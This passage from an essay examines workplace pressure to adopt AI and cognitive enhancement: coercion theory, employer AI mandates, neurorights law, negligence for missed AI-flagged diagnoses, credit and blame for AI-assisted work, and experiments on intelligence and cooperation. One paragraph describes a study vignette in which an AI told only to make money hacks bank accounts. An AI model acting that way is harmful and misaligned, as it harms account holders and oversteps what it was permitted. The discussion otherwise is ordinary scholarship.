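|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | – |
| 20% | 110 | 10 | 40 |
| 50% | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 140 | 40 | 10 |
| 100% | 150 | – | 0 |

As adoption rises from 20% to 80%, a refuser's shortfall grows from 10 to 40, even though her work hasn't changed. Augmenting would raise her output by 50 at any stage, so in that sense her incentive stays the same. But the motive for augmenting shifts from getting ahead, among early adopters, to avoiding failure among late ones. Early adopters also lose most of their margin as adoption spreads.

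Suppose the employer dismisses anyone who produces less than 80% of the standard. The refuser's 100 units fall below that threshold once the standard passes 125, which happens when more than half the workers have augmented. She loses her job even though nobody has ordered her to use anything and the firm may have no policy on AI.

The outcome depends on how the employer sets the standard. If it expects the median worker's output, the standard stays at 100 until half the workers have augmented and then jumps to 150, so a worker who refuses to augment would get very little warning. If it keeps the standard at 100, she never falls short, though she may still miss promotions. If augmented workers used the time they saved to go home early, the average would not rise.

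People design these arrangements and can change them. Arneson's *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* discusses the later book *From Chance to Choice* (2000), which Buchanan wrote with Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler. The book treats the choice of a cooperative scheme as a question of justice, with legitimate interests on both sides. People with lesser capacities have an interest in a scheme they can take part in. Everyone also has what the book calls a "maximizing interest" in the most productive scheme they can take part in effectively. The book tentatively suggests first bringing as many people as possible up to a good-enough level of participation, then giving productivity more weight.

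Arneson objects that this is an old problem, since every society has had disabled members, and that societies decide piece by piece rather than choosing one overall scheme. He argues, for example, that subsidising jobs for people with severe intellectual disabilities might be worthwhile even if simplifying all political debate for their benefit would not. For each decision, he would ask how much it improves people's lives and give extra weight to those who are worse off. He rejects a threshold of participation because any cut-off would be arbitrary and because bringing some people up to it could place too great a burden on others.

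Arneson is right that the decisions are separate. A hospital can use AI to plan its operations and still let patients book by telephone. His objection to thresholds is less convincing for accountability. Someone who just misses the deadline for an appeal gets no partial hearing. If a council published 3,000 pages of AI-written plans and allowed residents a week to object, only residents with AI could realistically answer. Douglas describes an extreme version, in which people who are far better at coordinating set up political arrangements that ordinary people cannot take part in.

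Buchanan was thinking mainly of people who cannot change their abilities. Most people who refuse AI could start using it tomorrow, so "disabled" is a misleading word for them. The word better fits people who cannot use AI, for example because it works badly in their language. Employers and public bodies owe more to those who cannot use AI than to those who refuse it, but a slower alternative, such as a paper form, would serve both groups.

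### Whether competitive pressure is coercion

Kiener explains in *Coercion* that coercion can invalidate a person's consent and reduce their blame for what they do under it. Most of the modern discussion of coercion goes back to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to make them worse off unless they comply, but not if it offers to make them better off for complying.

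"Worse off" needs a point of comparison, which Nozick called a baseline. It can be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick used the baseline that the recipient prefers, here the moral one, so he counted it as a threat.

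Suppose a law firm tells Maria, a paralegal, that she will lose her job unless she uses an AI model. This is a threat, because in the normal course of events she would expect to go on working as before. If the firm offers to hire an applicant on the condition that he agrees to use the model, that is an offer, because he had no job there to lose. The same policy can therefore be a threat to existing staff and an offer to applicants, so employers who want to avoid coercing anyone have a reason to introduce AI requirements through new contracts first.

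Alan Wertheimer's 1987 theory sets two conditions for coercion: the proposal must be wrong, and the person who receives it must be morally entitled to give in. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" meets the first condition, but "do your duties or I will fire you" does not. Whether the firm coerces Maria therefore depends on whether it may add AI to her duties. An employer usually may replace the software its staff use, but it has no such right to change their brain chemistry. This is a good reason to treat an order to use AI as less serious than an order to take a drug.

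Wertheimer's other condition matters when people give in and then harm someone. Suppose a hospital tells a radiologist to approve AI readings of scans faster than she can check them, or leave. If she knows that patients are likely to die as a result, she is probably not entitled to give in, and on this theory she could not excuse herself by saying that the hospital coerced her. The hospital would also be to blame, but she would still be accountable to the patients.

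Competitive pressure is different because nobody proposes anything. Maria's colleague, who finishes by noon with the help of AI, has not asked Maria to do the same. Kiener reports that almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group and cannot come from circumstances alone. Douglas mentions the view that competitive pressure is a "soft form of coercion", and the philosopher Joel Feinberg's theory comes closest to supporting it. Feinberg held that an offer coerces when refusing it would have an unacceptable consequence, even if the person making it did not create the situation, but his theory still requires someone to make the offer.

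So competitive pressure by itself is probably not coercion. If it were, Maria's colleague would have coerced her just by doing his job well, and much of what people agree to at work would be invalid. The pressure can still harm people, and someone in authority may be responsible for it, such as a manager who chose to measure everyone against the average. David Zimmerman argued that an offer coerces if the person who makes it also prevents the recipient from having something better. A firm that closes its ordinary career path and then offers the same staff an AI-based one comes close to this.

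The best baseline may also depend on why someone is asking. According to *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines could be useful, depending on the issue. Whether Maria deserves blame for a mistake she made with AI is a separate question from whether her firm treated her fairly, and the answers can differ.

Farah and colleagues add that a ban would also be coercive, because it would deny people a safe means of improving themselves in order to spare others the consequences of their own choice not to enhance. This is a fair objection to a general ban, but it does not apply to a rule that stops employers from requiring enhancement, since people could still choose to enhance.

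### The comparison with writing and computers

Defenders of enhancement often reply that earlier inventions created the same pressure. Greely and colleagues group drugs with writing, printing and laptops. They note that almost all children have to go to school, which takes away some of their liberty, and that employers may require qualifications. Hardly anyone thinks an employer wrongs an applicant by rejecting him because he cannot read.

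The comparison shows that pressure to adopt a technology is not wrong in itself. But mass literacy took generations, and governments built schools and paid teachers to help people learn. Even so, adults who could not read lost out, as did many older workers when offices adopted computers. This history is as much a reason to give people training and time as it is to accept the pressure.

The case against pressure is stronger when adoption endangers people's health. *On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* (Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini, 2023) lists raised heart rate and blood pressure, anxiety and insomnia among the side effects of methylphenidate and modafinil, along with a possible risk of addiction. Reading and using AI to draft a contract have no comparable dangers, so pressure to take drugs is worse in this respect than pressure to use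 AI.

Privacy can be a reason not to use AI at work. A book gives the employer no record of what a worker looks up, but an AI system can record every question she asks, including those that reveal what she does not know. Workplace computers already made some of this monitoring possible. Helmets that read brain activity would allow much more, because workers could not keep their attention or mood private.

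Another difference between literacy and AI is that someone who learns to read for a job can still read after leaving it, whereas someone who hands her work to AI may lose skills. Suppose that after some years her unaided output has dropped from 100 to 80. If she then gives up AI when the standard is 140, she will be 60 short, rather than the 40 she would have been with her old skills. Giving in to the pressure has made it harder for her to refuse later. This need not happen with every system, since an AI assistant can also make its users think for themselves.

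Pressure is also worse when people have no realistic alternative. A translator who dislikes AI can perhaps find clients who want human work, but a benefits claimant cannot choose another welfare office. How much choice workers have usually depends on their savings and how many other employers they can turn to, so a requirement that merely annoys one worker can be impossible for another to refuse.

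### Employers that require AI

In 2025 several technology companies adopted policies that put pressure on staff to use AI. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo in April that made regular use of AI a basic expectation of all staff. Teams that wanted to hire had to show why AI could not do the work, and managers would consider AI use in performance reviews. Lütke wrote that he did not think opting out was feasible. He also told employees that in a company growing by 20 to 40% a year, they had to improve at least that fast just to requalify for their jobs.

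Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went further. He said in an interview that August that he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding tools, and had called those who did not to a meeting on Saturday. Some had good reasons, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired the others. Nozick would call this a threat. In November, Business Insider reported that Meta would judge employees in 2026 partly on what they had achieved with AI.

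Wertheimer's first condition is harder to settle. Coinbase did not endanger its engineers' health, and engineers with those skills could probably find other work. But a firm that wants better software could judge the software itself. Checking whether people have used a particular tool is a reasonable way to get them to try something unfamiliar, but it is much less reasonable once they have tried it and found they work better without it.

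These are technology companies whose leaders were enthusiastic about AI, so they are weak evidence about hospitals or small shops. Across the wider American workforce, Gallup found that the share of employees who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, 52% of workers said they were worried about the future effects of AI in the workplace and 36% said they were hopeful. Neither survey measures pressure, since workers can use AI gladly, and those who worry about it may mainly fear losing their jobs to it. Asking workers whether they could stop using AI without being penalised would be a better measure.

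### Whether rights to refuse cover AI

Some lawyers and philosophers defend cognitive liberty, the right to alter one's own mind or to refuse to. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, supports this right and thinks regulators can properly deal with employers who require enhancement. Fekete is the chief science officer of a neurotechnology company and argues for developing far stronger enhancements, but still warns that this freedom has limits, because a choice may be "voluntary in law while becoming expensive in practice".

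Inglese and Lavazza would make some protections impossible to waive. They worry that people who give up their mental privacy or integrity for stronger technology will gain an advantage over everyone who keeps them. Banning such waivers outside medicine would reduce this competitive pressure, which an ordinary right to refuse does not. But it would also stop adults from making choices that harm nobody else, a drawback of bans that Farah and colleagues described. Inglese and Lavazza accept this drawback because some changes to the brain may be irreversible, a reason that hardly applies to an AI subscription.

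Chile has gone furthest in writing such ideas into law. In October 2021, Law 21.383 amended its constitution to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their life and physical and psychological integrity. The amendment gives special protection to "brain activity, as well as the information coming from it". In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court relied on the amendment when ordering the company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator.

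A separate bill would regulate neurotechnology in more detail. Cornejo-Plaza and Saracini (2023) quote its definition, which covers devices, methods or instruments that connect with the nervous system and record brain activity. They complain that the bill does not make clear whether it covers drugs, unlike a British proposal that explicitly excludes them. The bill also had no specific article on fair access to enhancement, although access was one of the ideas behind the campaign. A right of access would do little for people who want to refuse enhancement, and could add to the pressure on them because they could no longer give cost as a reason.

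An AI model on a screen does not connect with anyone's nervous system, so it falls outside the bill's definition. The constitutional amendment is broader, and a Chilean worker could perhaps argue under it that an AI system harmed her psychological integrity, for instance by monitoring her so closely that she became ill. She would have a much weaker case if her only complaint was that she had to use the system.

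The extended mind thesis would do little to close this gap, because it covers only tools that a person already relies on. Inglese and Lavazza point out that the thesis makes the boundary between a person and a machine hard to draw. If an AI model can be part of someone's mind, laws that protect the mind might cover it. A devoted user would then have grounds to object when a company cut off her AI model, but a newcomer who did not want one would get little help.

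UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Fekete notes that it addresses fair access. It also advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity or build profiles of their staff, and calls for explicit consent and full transparency. These limits are sensible, but UNESCO recommendations do not bind governments as a treaty does. The Recommendation's main concern is also technology that measures or acts on the nervous system, not employers requiring staff to use an ordinary AI model.

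Employment rules and contracts can cover AI directly, because they govern what an employer may demand, whatever the technology. Appel's proposal would need only a broader definition of enhancement to include AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won a contract under which studios could not require a writer to use AI. Few workers have a union that strong. Such a clause also does not stop the standard for output from rising. In the worked example, the refuser loses her job because she produces less than 80% of the average, so a rule against compulsory AI would not save her. She would also need an agreement on how much work the employer may expect, or on how fast it may raise its targets.

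The school limits of September 2026 also apply directly to AI. Education Week reported that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. These measures don't give students a right to refuse AI, but they can have a similar effect for a child who would rather work unaided. If nobody in the class uses AI, the teacher can keep basing expectations on what a child can do alone.

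The objection that bans are coercive is weaker in schools, which already decide a great deal for children. Greely and colleagues also treat children as a special case because children cannot make such decisions themselves. But teachers cannot watch what pupils do at home. If enough parents allow AI there, homework will improve and teachers may start to expect more of everyone, including pupils who followed the ban.

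## Whether greater ability brings greater duties

A worker who refuses to use AI may lose her job without having done anything wrong. But if a surgeon refuses a safe aid that would have prevented a patient's death, the family might say she owed it to the patient to use it. Their complaint rests on the idea that people who can do more have greater duties. If so, augmented people would also owe more to unaugmented people.

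### Responsibility and capacity

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). A captain is responsible for his passengers' safety because of his role, and a storm is responsible for a wreck only in the sense of having caused it. A person has what Hart called capacity responsibility if he can understand what the rules require, reason about it and control what he does. Hart thought it unfair to punish people who lacked this capacity or a fair opportunity to use it.

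Reduced capacity reduces responsibility, as in young children and people with severe dementia. The philosopher Nicole Vincent (2009), in *Cognitive Enhancement and Increased Responsibility*, asked whether increased capacity also increases responsibility, and gave three reasons to think so. Adults expect more of a bright child and may hold her responsible for more. People who get more training often acquire new responsibilities. The legal scholar Stephen Morse has also argued that people with hypomania, a state of unusual energy, sometimes think more clearly than others and may then be "hyper responsible".

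Suppose two surveyors inspect similar houses, and neither warns the buyer that the ground is sinking. The first has only her eyes and a spirit level, and no cracks are visible yet. The second has an AI system that compares satellite measurements of the ground and would have shown him the problem in a minute. Only the first can say that she could not have known. If people have fewer excuses the more harm they can foresee and prevent, augmented people will be to blame for some harms that would otherwise be nobody's fault.

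But people need an excuse only when they have failed to do something they should have done. The surveyor owes the buyer a warning because the buyer hired him. A neighbour with the same AI system has the same capacity but no duty to check every house that comes up for sale. Nobody can use all their capacities at once, either. If the system can look for 500 hazards and the surveyor needs a minute to read each result, reading them all would take more than eight hours per house.

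Vincent's three reasons don't establish that greater ability brings greater responsibility. Adults who expected more of a bright child are often disappointed in her without being entitled to blame her. Trained people mostly get their new duties from the jobs they accept, and a medical graduate who never practises has no patients to be responsible for. Clear thinking during hypomania may show only that the person has no excuse. Many philosophers think that anyone who understands and controls their conduct well enough is fully responsible, and that extra ability doesn't make them more so. In a later abstract, Vincent acknowledged reservations about extending the principle upwards, but pointed out that legal standards assume a limit on human mental capacities and might need to change if people exceeded it.

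A standard that rose with each person's ability would also be hard to apply, because a court would have to find out what this particular surveyor could have foreseen, and he would have a reason to understate it. Courts mostly avoid the problem by asking what a reasonable member of the profession would have done. However, American negligence law lets them consider a person's superior skill or knowledge, which is easiest when there is a record of it. A surveyor who read the satellite result and kept quiet is more to blame than one who never looked, and a court could tell which he was from the system's log.

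### Whether surgeons and pilots must enhance themselves

In *With cognitive enhancement comes great responsibility?*, Maslen, Santoni de Sio and Faber distinguish a responsibility to enhance oneself from the responsibilities someone might acquire once enhanced. Most of the debate about the duty to enhance concerns surgeons and pilots, whose mistakes can kill people.

Santoni de Sio, Faulmüller and Vincent (2014), in *How cognitive enhancement can change our duties*, argue that surgeons could have a duty to take enhancing drugs if the drugs became safe and effective, at least in emergencies when a tired surgeon cannot nap or hand over to a colleague. They compare the drugs to antiseptics. When surgeons first cleaned their hands with carbolic acid, nobody had established how well it worked or how safe it was, and few could get it. Now that antiseptics are proven, cheap and available everywhere,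 no surgeon can reasonably refuse to use them.

Carbolic acid does not act on the brain, so Santoni de Sio and colleagues add the example of drivers with epilepsy or diabetes, whom society expects to take medication that does, in order to protect other people. They argue that for this purpose it makes little difference whether a drug treats or enhances. They also cite 2009 guidance from Queensland's health department, which suggested that tired surgeons could take up to 400 mg of caffeine, or about five or six cups of coffee. The department preferred caffeine to drugs such as modafinil because it was cheaper and easier to get. If those were its only reasons, it might recommend modafinil once the price fell.

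These examples support only a duty to reach the normal standard. A diabetic driver takes medication to be as safe as an ordinary driver, and a tired surgeon would take modafinil to perform as well as a rested one. A post on a BMJ medical ethics blog distinguishes a duty to stay above a reasonable minimum from a duty to function as well as possible. Neither example shows that a rested surgeon must make herself better than normal. Antiseptics are a better precedent for a duty to exceed the normal standard, because they raised the minimum for everyone.

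The evidence on the drugs was too weak to support either duty. Modafinil can reduce the effects of fatigue, but in 2014 nobody had established that it reduced fatal errors by surgeons or pilots. The later review by Roberts and colleagues found small effects and covered only people who had slept normally.

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the surgeon owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused her harm by doing so. In England the standard comes from the 1957 case *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*. A surgeon meets it if a responsible group of surgeons would support what she did. According to *Medicolegal issues in surgery*, the support of 5 to 10% of surgeons is enough. A court can reject the group's opinion if it has no logical basis, but courts rarely do this.

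In *Must the surgeon take the pill?* (2014), Goold and Maslen concluded that the law is highly unlikely to require surgeons to treat their fatigue with enhancing drugs. In a second paper, on modafinil and clinical negligence, they identified causation as a further obstacle, since the patient would have to show that the drug would have prevented the error. Santoni de Sio and colleagues reply that the conclusion about surgeons depends on doubts about whether the drugs work and are safe. They add that Goold and Maslen accept that a duty might arise in some emergencies if a drug proved safe and effective.

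A standard based on what professionals already do can protect a whole profession that is slow to adopt something useful. An American appeals court rejected such protection in the 1932 case of the tugboat *T. J. Hooper*. Two barges sank in a storm, and the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. AI is more like the radio than like modafinil, because a surgeon can use it without putting anything into her body.

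### Whether responsibility would grow without limit

In *The Case Against Perfection*, Sandel feared that duties of this kind would multiply in an "explosion" of responsibility as people gained control over things that used to be a matter of luck. A coach can already blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place, and might one day blame him for being too short. Parents might have to justify the traits they chose for their children and the ones they failed to choose.

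Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive enhancement, hyperagency, and responsibility explosion*, considers the worry that enhancement might make people's lives worse by giving them too much control and therefore too much to answer for. Gordon grants that the worry looks persuasive at first, but concludes that it is not a good reason to resist enhancement. The difference between capacity and duty supports that conclusion, because responsibility would grow without limit only if people had to do everything they could. A player owes his team effort, but he never promised to be any particular height, and he would not owe them extra height just because a drug could provide it.

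Sandel may still be right about how people will behave. The philosopher Saskia Nagel argued that others would hold enhanced people responsible for more of the risks in society. Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), pointed out that this is not bad in itself, but suggested that it would become an objection if the expectation to manage these risks burdened people and made them anxious. An unfair expectation can do this as easily as a fair one, so the coach's expectations could still burden the player even if he has no duty to be taller.

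Unaugmented people could also get more blame for their own misfortunes. Danaher's *Human Enhancement, Social Solidarity and the Distribution of Responsibility* discusses the fear, shared by Sandel and the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, that greater control over ourselves would weaken solidarity. People may be less willing to help someone whose bad luck looks like a choice. A patient who ignored a lump for a year might get less sympathy if he could have asked a free AI model about it on the first day. Doctors and insurers would have to remember that he may not have known what to ask.

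### When AI changes who is fit to be held responsible

AI can improve or impair the capacities on which responsibility depends. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) consider "AI extenders", devices that do a substantial part of their user's thinking. They hold that moral agents must be able to choose freely, work out what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and be both motivated and able to do it. They imagine six people, each with a device that changes whether that person meets one of these conditions.

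Riku has trouble reading other people's emotions and often upsets them without noticing. A smart helmet shows him how they feel, so he becomes responsible for how he treats them in situations where he used to have an excuse. Devices also give Mari better control of her impulses and Lisa, who is depressed, the motivation to act on her decisions. By contrast, Reko lets an assistant plan his days until he no longer feels in charge of his choices. Jari's memory aid sometimes presents events that never happened, and he begins to base moral decisions on them. Sari hands her hardest moral decisions to a device and stops caring about doing right.

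The devices are hypothetical, though Telakivi and colleagues think existing technology could support them. The three who lose capacities also chose their devices. We hold a drunk driver responsible for a crash because he decided to drink, and the same reasoning would apply to Jari if he had known that the memory aid produced false information. Telakivi and colleagues agree that users' responsibility depends partly on whether they opted in and understood the risks. They add that opting out becomes harder as more of society depends on such technology, which would make the drunk-driver comparison less fair.

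Few AI users today are as impaired as Reko. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the designers who could not explain the models their agent had built could still judge whether they understood them. If they had given such a model to an employer as their own analysis, they would have been to blame for not understanding it.

### Credit and blame for AI-assisted work

In *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* (2023), the philosopher Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Danaher and others proposed that AI affects credit and blame differently. People have to contribute some effort, talent or sacrifice to deserve credit for a good result, and AI reduces the need for all three. But they can deserve blame for a bad result just by being careless, which is as easy with AI as without it.

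Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public thinks this way. Their 1,802 participants, in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore, each read about Robin, a character who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Robin wrote the post unaided, generated it with a standard AI model, or generated it with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post turned out either to help many people or to spread harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows the differences between average ratings, with asterisks marking those that are statistically significant. A programming error spoiled the unaided condition in Singapore.

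| Country | Credit: standard AI compared with no AI | Credit: personalised AI compared with standard AI | Blame: standard AI compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* |
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 |
| Singapore | – | +17.6* | – |

In all three countries that had a comparison, Robin got less credit for a post written with standard AI, but not significantly less blame. British participants even blamed Robin more. One American participant gave the usual reason for blame: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." With the personalised model, Robin got about as much credit as for writing the post alone, apparently because people saw Robin's earlier work in it.

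Robin was careless in every version, so the experiment does not show how people would judge someone who checked the AI's work properly and still missed an error. It also involved a blog post, which has no patient or client. But if the pattern holds in professional work, AI users can expect less praise when things go well and no less blame when they go badly, which would give them a reason to check their work.

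Blame may shift when the AI acts more independently. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human or an AI was told only to make money and chose to do so by hacking bank accounts. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. Someone who gives an AI agent a vague goal might therefore escape some of the blame that Robin got for personally publishing the post.

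Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to each act as jurors in two of four cases, which included a fake kidnapping and a weight-loss plan. They divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it, and the AI. About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it. When people had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user 27% to 73% of the time, depending on the method of calculation.

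Suppose a victim loses $100,000, and a juror assigns 10% of the fault to her and 20% to the AI. In most American states she would recover $90,000 if the AI's share went to the company, but only $70,000 if it went to her, even though her conduct was the same. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims recover everything they are owed from any company or user who failed to take reasonable care with the AI. This would protect victims when the user cannot pay, but a victim's award would still shrink by whatever share of the fault the jury moved to her. The participants decided alone, and real jurors might correct one another.

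### A missed diagnosis

Suppose a radiologist, Dr Shah, looks at Tom's chest X-ray, sees nothing wrong and sends him home. A year later another doctor finds lung cancer. The hospital had an AI system that would have flagged a small shadow on the first X-ray, but Dr Shah did not use it.

She owed Tom reasonable care, not every finding the best available method could have produced. Whether reasonable care included using the AI depends on how good it was and how much of her time it would have taken. If the hospital had tested it on patients like Tom, and it ran in a few seconds and left her time to look at what it flagged, she probably ought to have used it. Her preference for working unaided would be a poor reason to expose him to a greater risk. If the system was untested, or raised so many false alarms that she would have had less time for other patients, she could reasonably have left it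 off.

Her legal position may be stronger. Under the *Bolam* test, she has a good defence as long as a responsible group of radiologists still reads X-rays without AI. That defence weakens as the group shrinks, and it would already be much weaker if the hospital had told its staff to use the system. A court following *T. J. Hooper* could find her negligent even if most of her colleagues also read X-rays without AI.

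Now suppose she did use the system, saw the alert and dismissed it. She can no longer say that she did not know, but she may still have been careful. Imagine 1,000 X-rays, of which 10 show cancer. The system catches 9 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of its 59 alerts are right, so a radiologist who dismisses an alert will usually be correct. She owes Tom a second look and a reason for disagreeing, preferably in writing. If the system had found nothing, she would still have owed him her own careful reading, because the system misses one cancer in ten.

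Jurors may be less forgiving. In 2025 the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported an experiment in which American adults judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the case did not involve AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The pattern was similar for a missed lung cancer. Telling people how often the AI raised false alarms helped the radiologist in the brain case. We can't infer from the 56% how jurors would treat Dr Shah for leaving the system off, because the radiologist in that version had not declined to use one.

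If overriding an alert is legally riskier than never seeing it, doctors have a reason to avoid the system or to follow it against their own judgment, and either could harm patients. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned in 2019 that existing liability rules encourage doctors to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. Judging doctors by their reasons for disagreeing with an alert would be better for patients than judging them by whether the alert turned out to be right.

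Tom also has to prove that the missed alert made a difference. This is easier for him than for a patient whose surgeon declined modafinil, because an expert can run his X-ray through the AI again, while nobody can repeat an operation with the same surgeon on the drug. The result would still not show that Dr Shah would have acted on the alert, or that earlier treatment would have saved Tom. English courts have been strict on the last point. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the delay cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The patient lost because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment.

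The test also has to use the version of the system that the hospital had on the day of the X-ray, since a later one might catch shadows the old one missed. The supplier may have replaced that version several times by the time Tom sues, and Tom may not even know the hospital had such a system. The hospital and the supplier hold nearly all the evidence, so they should have to keep the old version or its results, and a record of who saw each alert and what they did about it.

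## Whether moral character improves with cognitive ability

Rules on keeping evidence would matter less if people became more honest as they became more capable. A hospital with honest managers would hand over the records of Tom's X-ray without a court order. Some defenders of enhancement expect more capable people to be somewhat more moral. Others think greater ability only makes people more effective at what they already wanted to do.

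Cognitive ability may also improve some parts of moral character but not others. A lawyer who reasons well about ethics may still lie to a client, and a shrewd trader may keep his word only to partners who can hurt him. We therefore need separate evidence on moral reasoning, cooperation, honesty, concern for others and restraint in using power. Restraint probably matters most to unaugmented people, and it is hard to test in a laboratory.

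### Whether thinking well requires being good

The philosophers Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that anyone who sets out to improve a mind must also aim at certain moral goods. They were replying to Persson and Savulescu, who think pursuing cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement is too dangerous.

Carter and Gordon count an enhancement as cognitive if it aims at cognitive flourishing, which takes more than collecting knowledge. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make everyday decisions. He lacks practical wisdom, which is knowing how to live well. They also imagine Matilda, who knows a lot of science and follows a columnist's detailed advice on how to live, but never asks why any of it is true. She lacks theoretical wisdom, a deep understanding of important subjects. Carter and Gordon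 argue that wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, because nobody can live well without knowing how to, and most writers on wisdom think that a wise person cannot be wicked.

They also argue in the other direction, from morality to thinking. Morality depends on emotions such as gratitude, anger and compassion, and many philosophers hold that emotions are at least partly judgments. On Martha Nussbaum's theory, anger at someone is the judgment that they have wronged you. If so, a person whose judgments improve may also become angry at the right people.

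This is a good argument about what cognitive enhancement should aim at, but we can learn little from it about what any actual enhancement does. Carter and Gordon themselves call it obviously implausible that cognitive enhancement is enough to make someone morally better. A drug that doubled Derek's memory might only help him remember more statistics. An AI model resembles Matilda's columnist, since it gives people sound advice that they may never understand. The claim that a wise person cannot be wicked is also disputable. Dennis Whitcomb, the philosopher whose survey of wisdom Carter and Gordon rely on, does not accept it.

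Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018) argue in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou* that morally neutral abilities, such as a longer attention span, can improve how people behave. A nurse who can still concentrate at the end of a shift is more likely to notice that a patient is in pain. They also discuss John Harris's view that morality consists of reasoned judgment, so people who claim to act morally must be ready to defend what they do. Accountability requires such a defence, but someone who is good at giving reasons can also defend bad conduct.

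Immanuel Kant argued against this view in 1785, writing that intelligence, courage and self-control can become extremely bad if the will that uses them is not good, and that a cool head makes a scoundrel far more dangerous. Carter and Gordon could agree, because a scoundrel is not wise. The practical disagreement is about how often people gain ability without gaining wisdom, and only evidence about behaviour can settle that.

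### Cooperation among able people

A player always does better by cheating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but in a repeated game players can reward or punish one another later. The economist Garett Jones reviewed repeated games that researchers had run at many American universities between 1959 and 2003. He estimated that students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Universities differ in many other ways, such as how rich their students are, so this comparison alone can't show that cognitive ability caused the difference.

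In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018) created two groups that had different intelligence scores but were otherwise similar. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose to almost 100% among the high scorers and fell among the low scorers.

*cooperative smarts* (2015), a blog post on an early version of the study, quotes estimates of how participants played. Low scorers used an "always cheat" strategy more than half the time, while high scorers almost never did. About 67% of high scorers' play and around 45% of low scorers' followed one of two conditional strategies. In "tit for tat", a player copies the partner's last move, and in "grim", a player cooperates until the partner cheats once, then never cooperates again. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel likewise found that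 pairs with higher average scores cooperated more, and that high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

Jones explains the pattern in an essay for Evonomics. He thinks people with higher IQs are quicker to see what game they are playing, and more patient, so they think about the rewards of long-term cooperation. Both are forms of foresight that a completely selfish person could have.

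Suppose two players earn 3 points each in any round where both cooperate, and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the victim earns nothing. Each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another. A partner who can retaliate plays "grim", and one who cannot always cooperates. The table shows how much a player can expect to earn in total.

| Partner | Chance of another round | Always cooperating | Always cheating |
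|---|---|---|---|
| Can retaliate | 3 in 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Can retaliate | 1 in 4 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Cannot retaliate | 3 in 4 | 12 | 20 |

A selfish player with good foresight cooperates in the top row and cheats in the other two. An observer who saw only the top row might mistake this player for a kind one.

The experiments fit this explanation. When Proto and colleagues made another round less likely, the difference between the groups disappeared. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), they also compared groups that differed in agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness. The more agreeable groups cooperated more for a while, but this effect faded, whereas the effect of intelligence lasted. When people play only once, about half of them cooperate, even though defecting would earn them more. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot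 prisoner's dilemma game* reports that more intelligent people are less likely to cooperate in this situation.

Cooperation out of foresight still benefits the other player, and most dealings between neighbours or colleagues are repeated. But it lasts only as long as both sides expect to meet again and can punish cheating. If a capability gap leaves the weaker side unable to retaliate, the stronger side's foresight stops protecting them and becomes a reason to cheat them.

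### Playing against someone less able

Proto and colleagues had high scorers play with high scorers, but augmentation will often bring together people of very different abilities. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players each other's scores before a repeated game. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted a partner less once they knew that the partner had a lower score.

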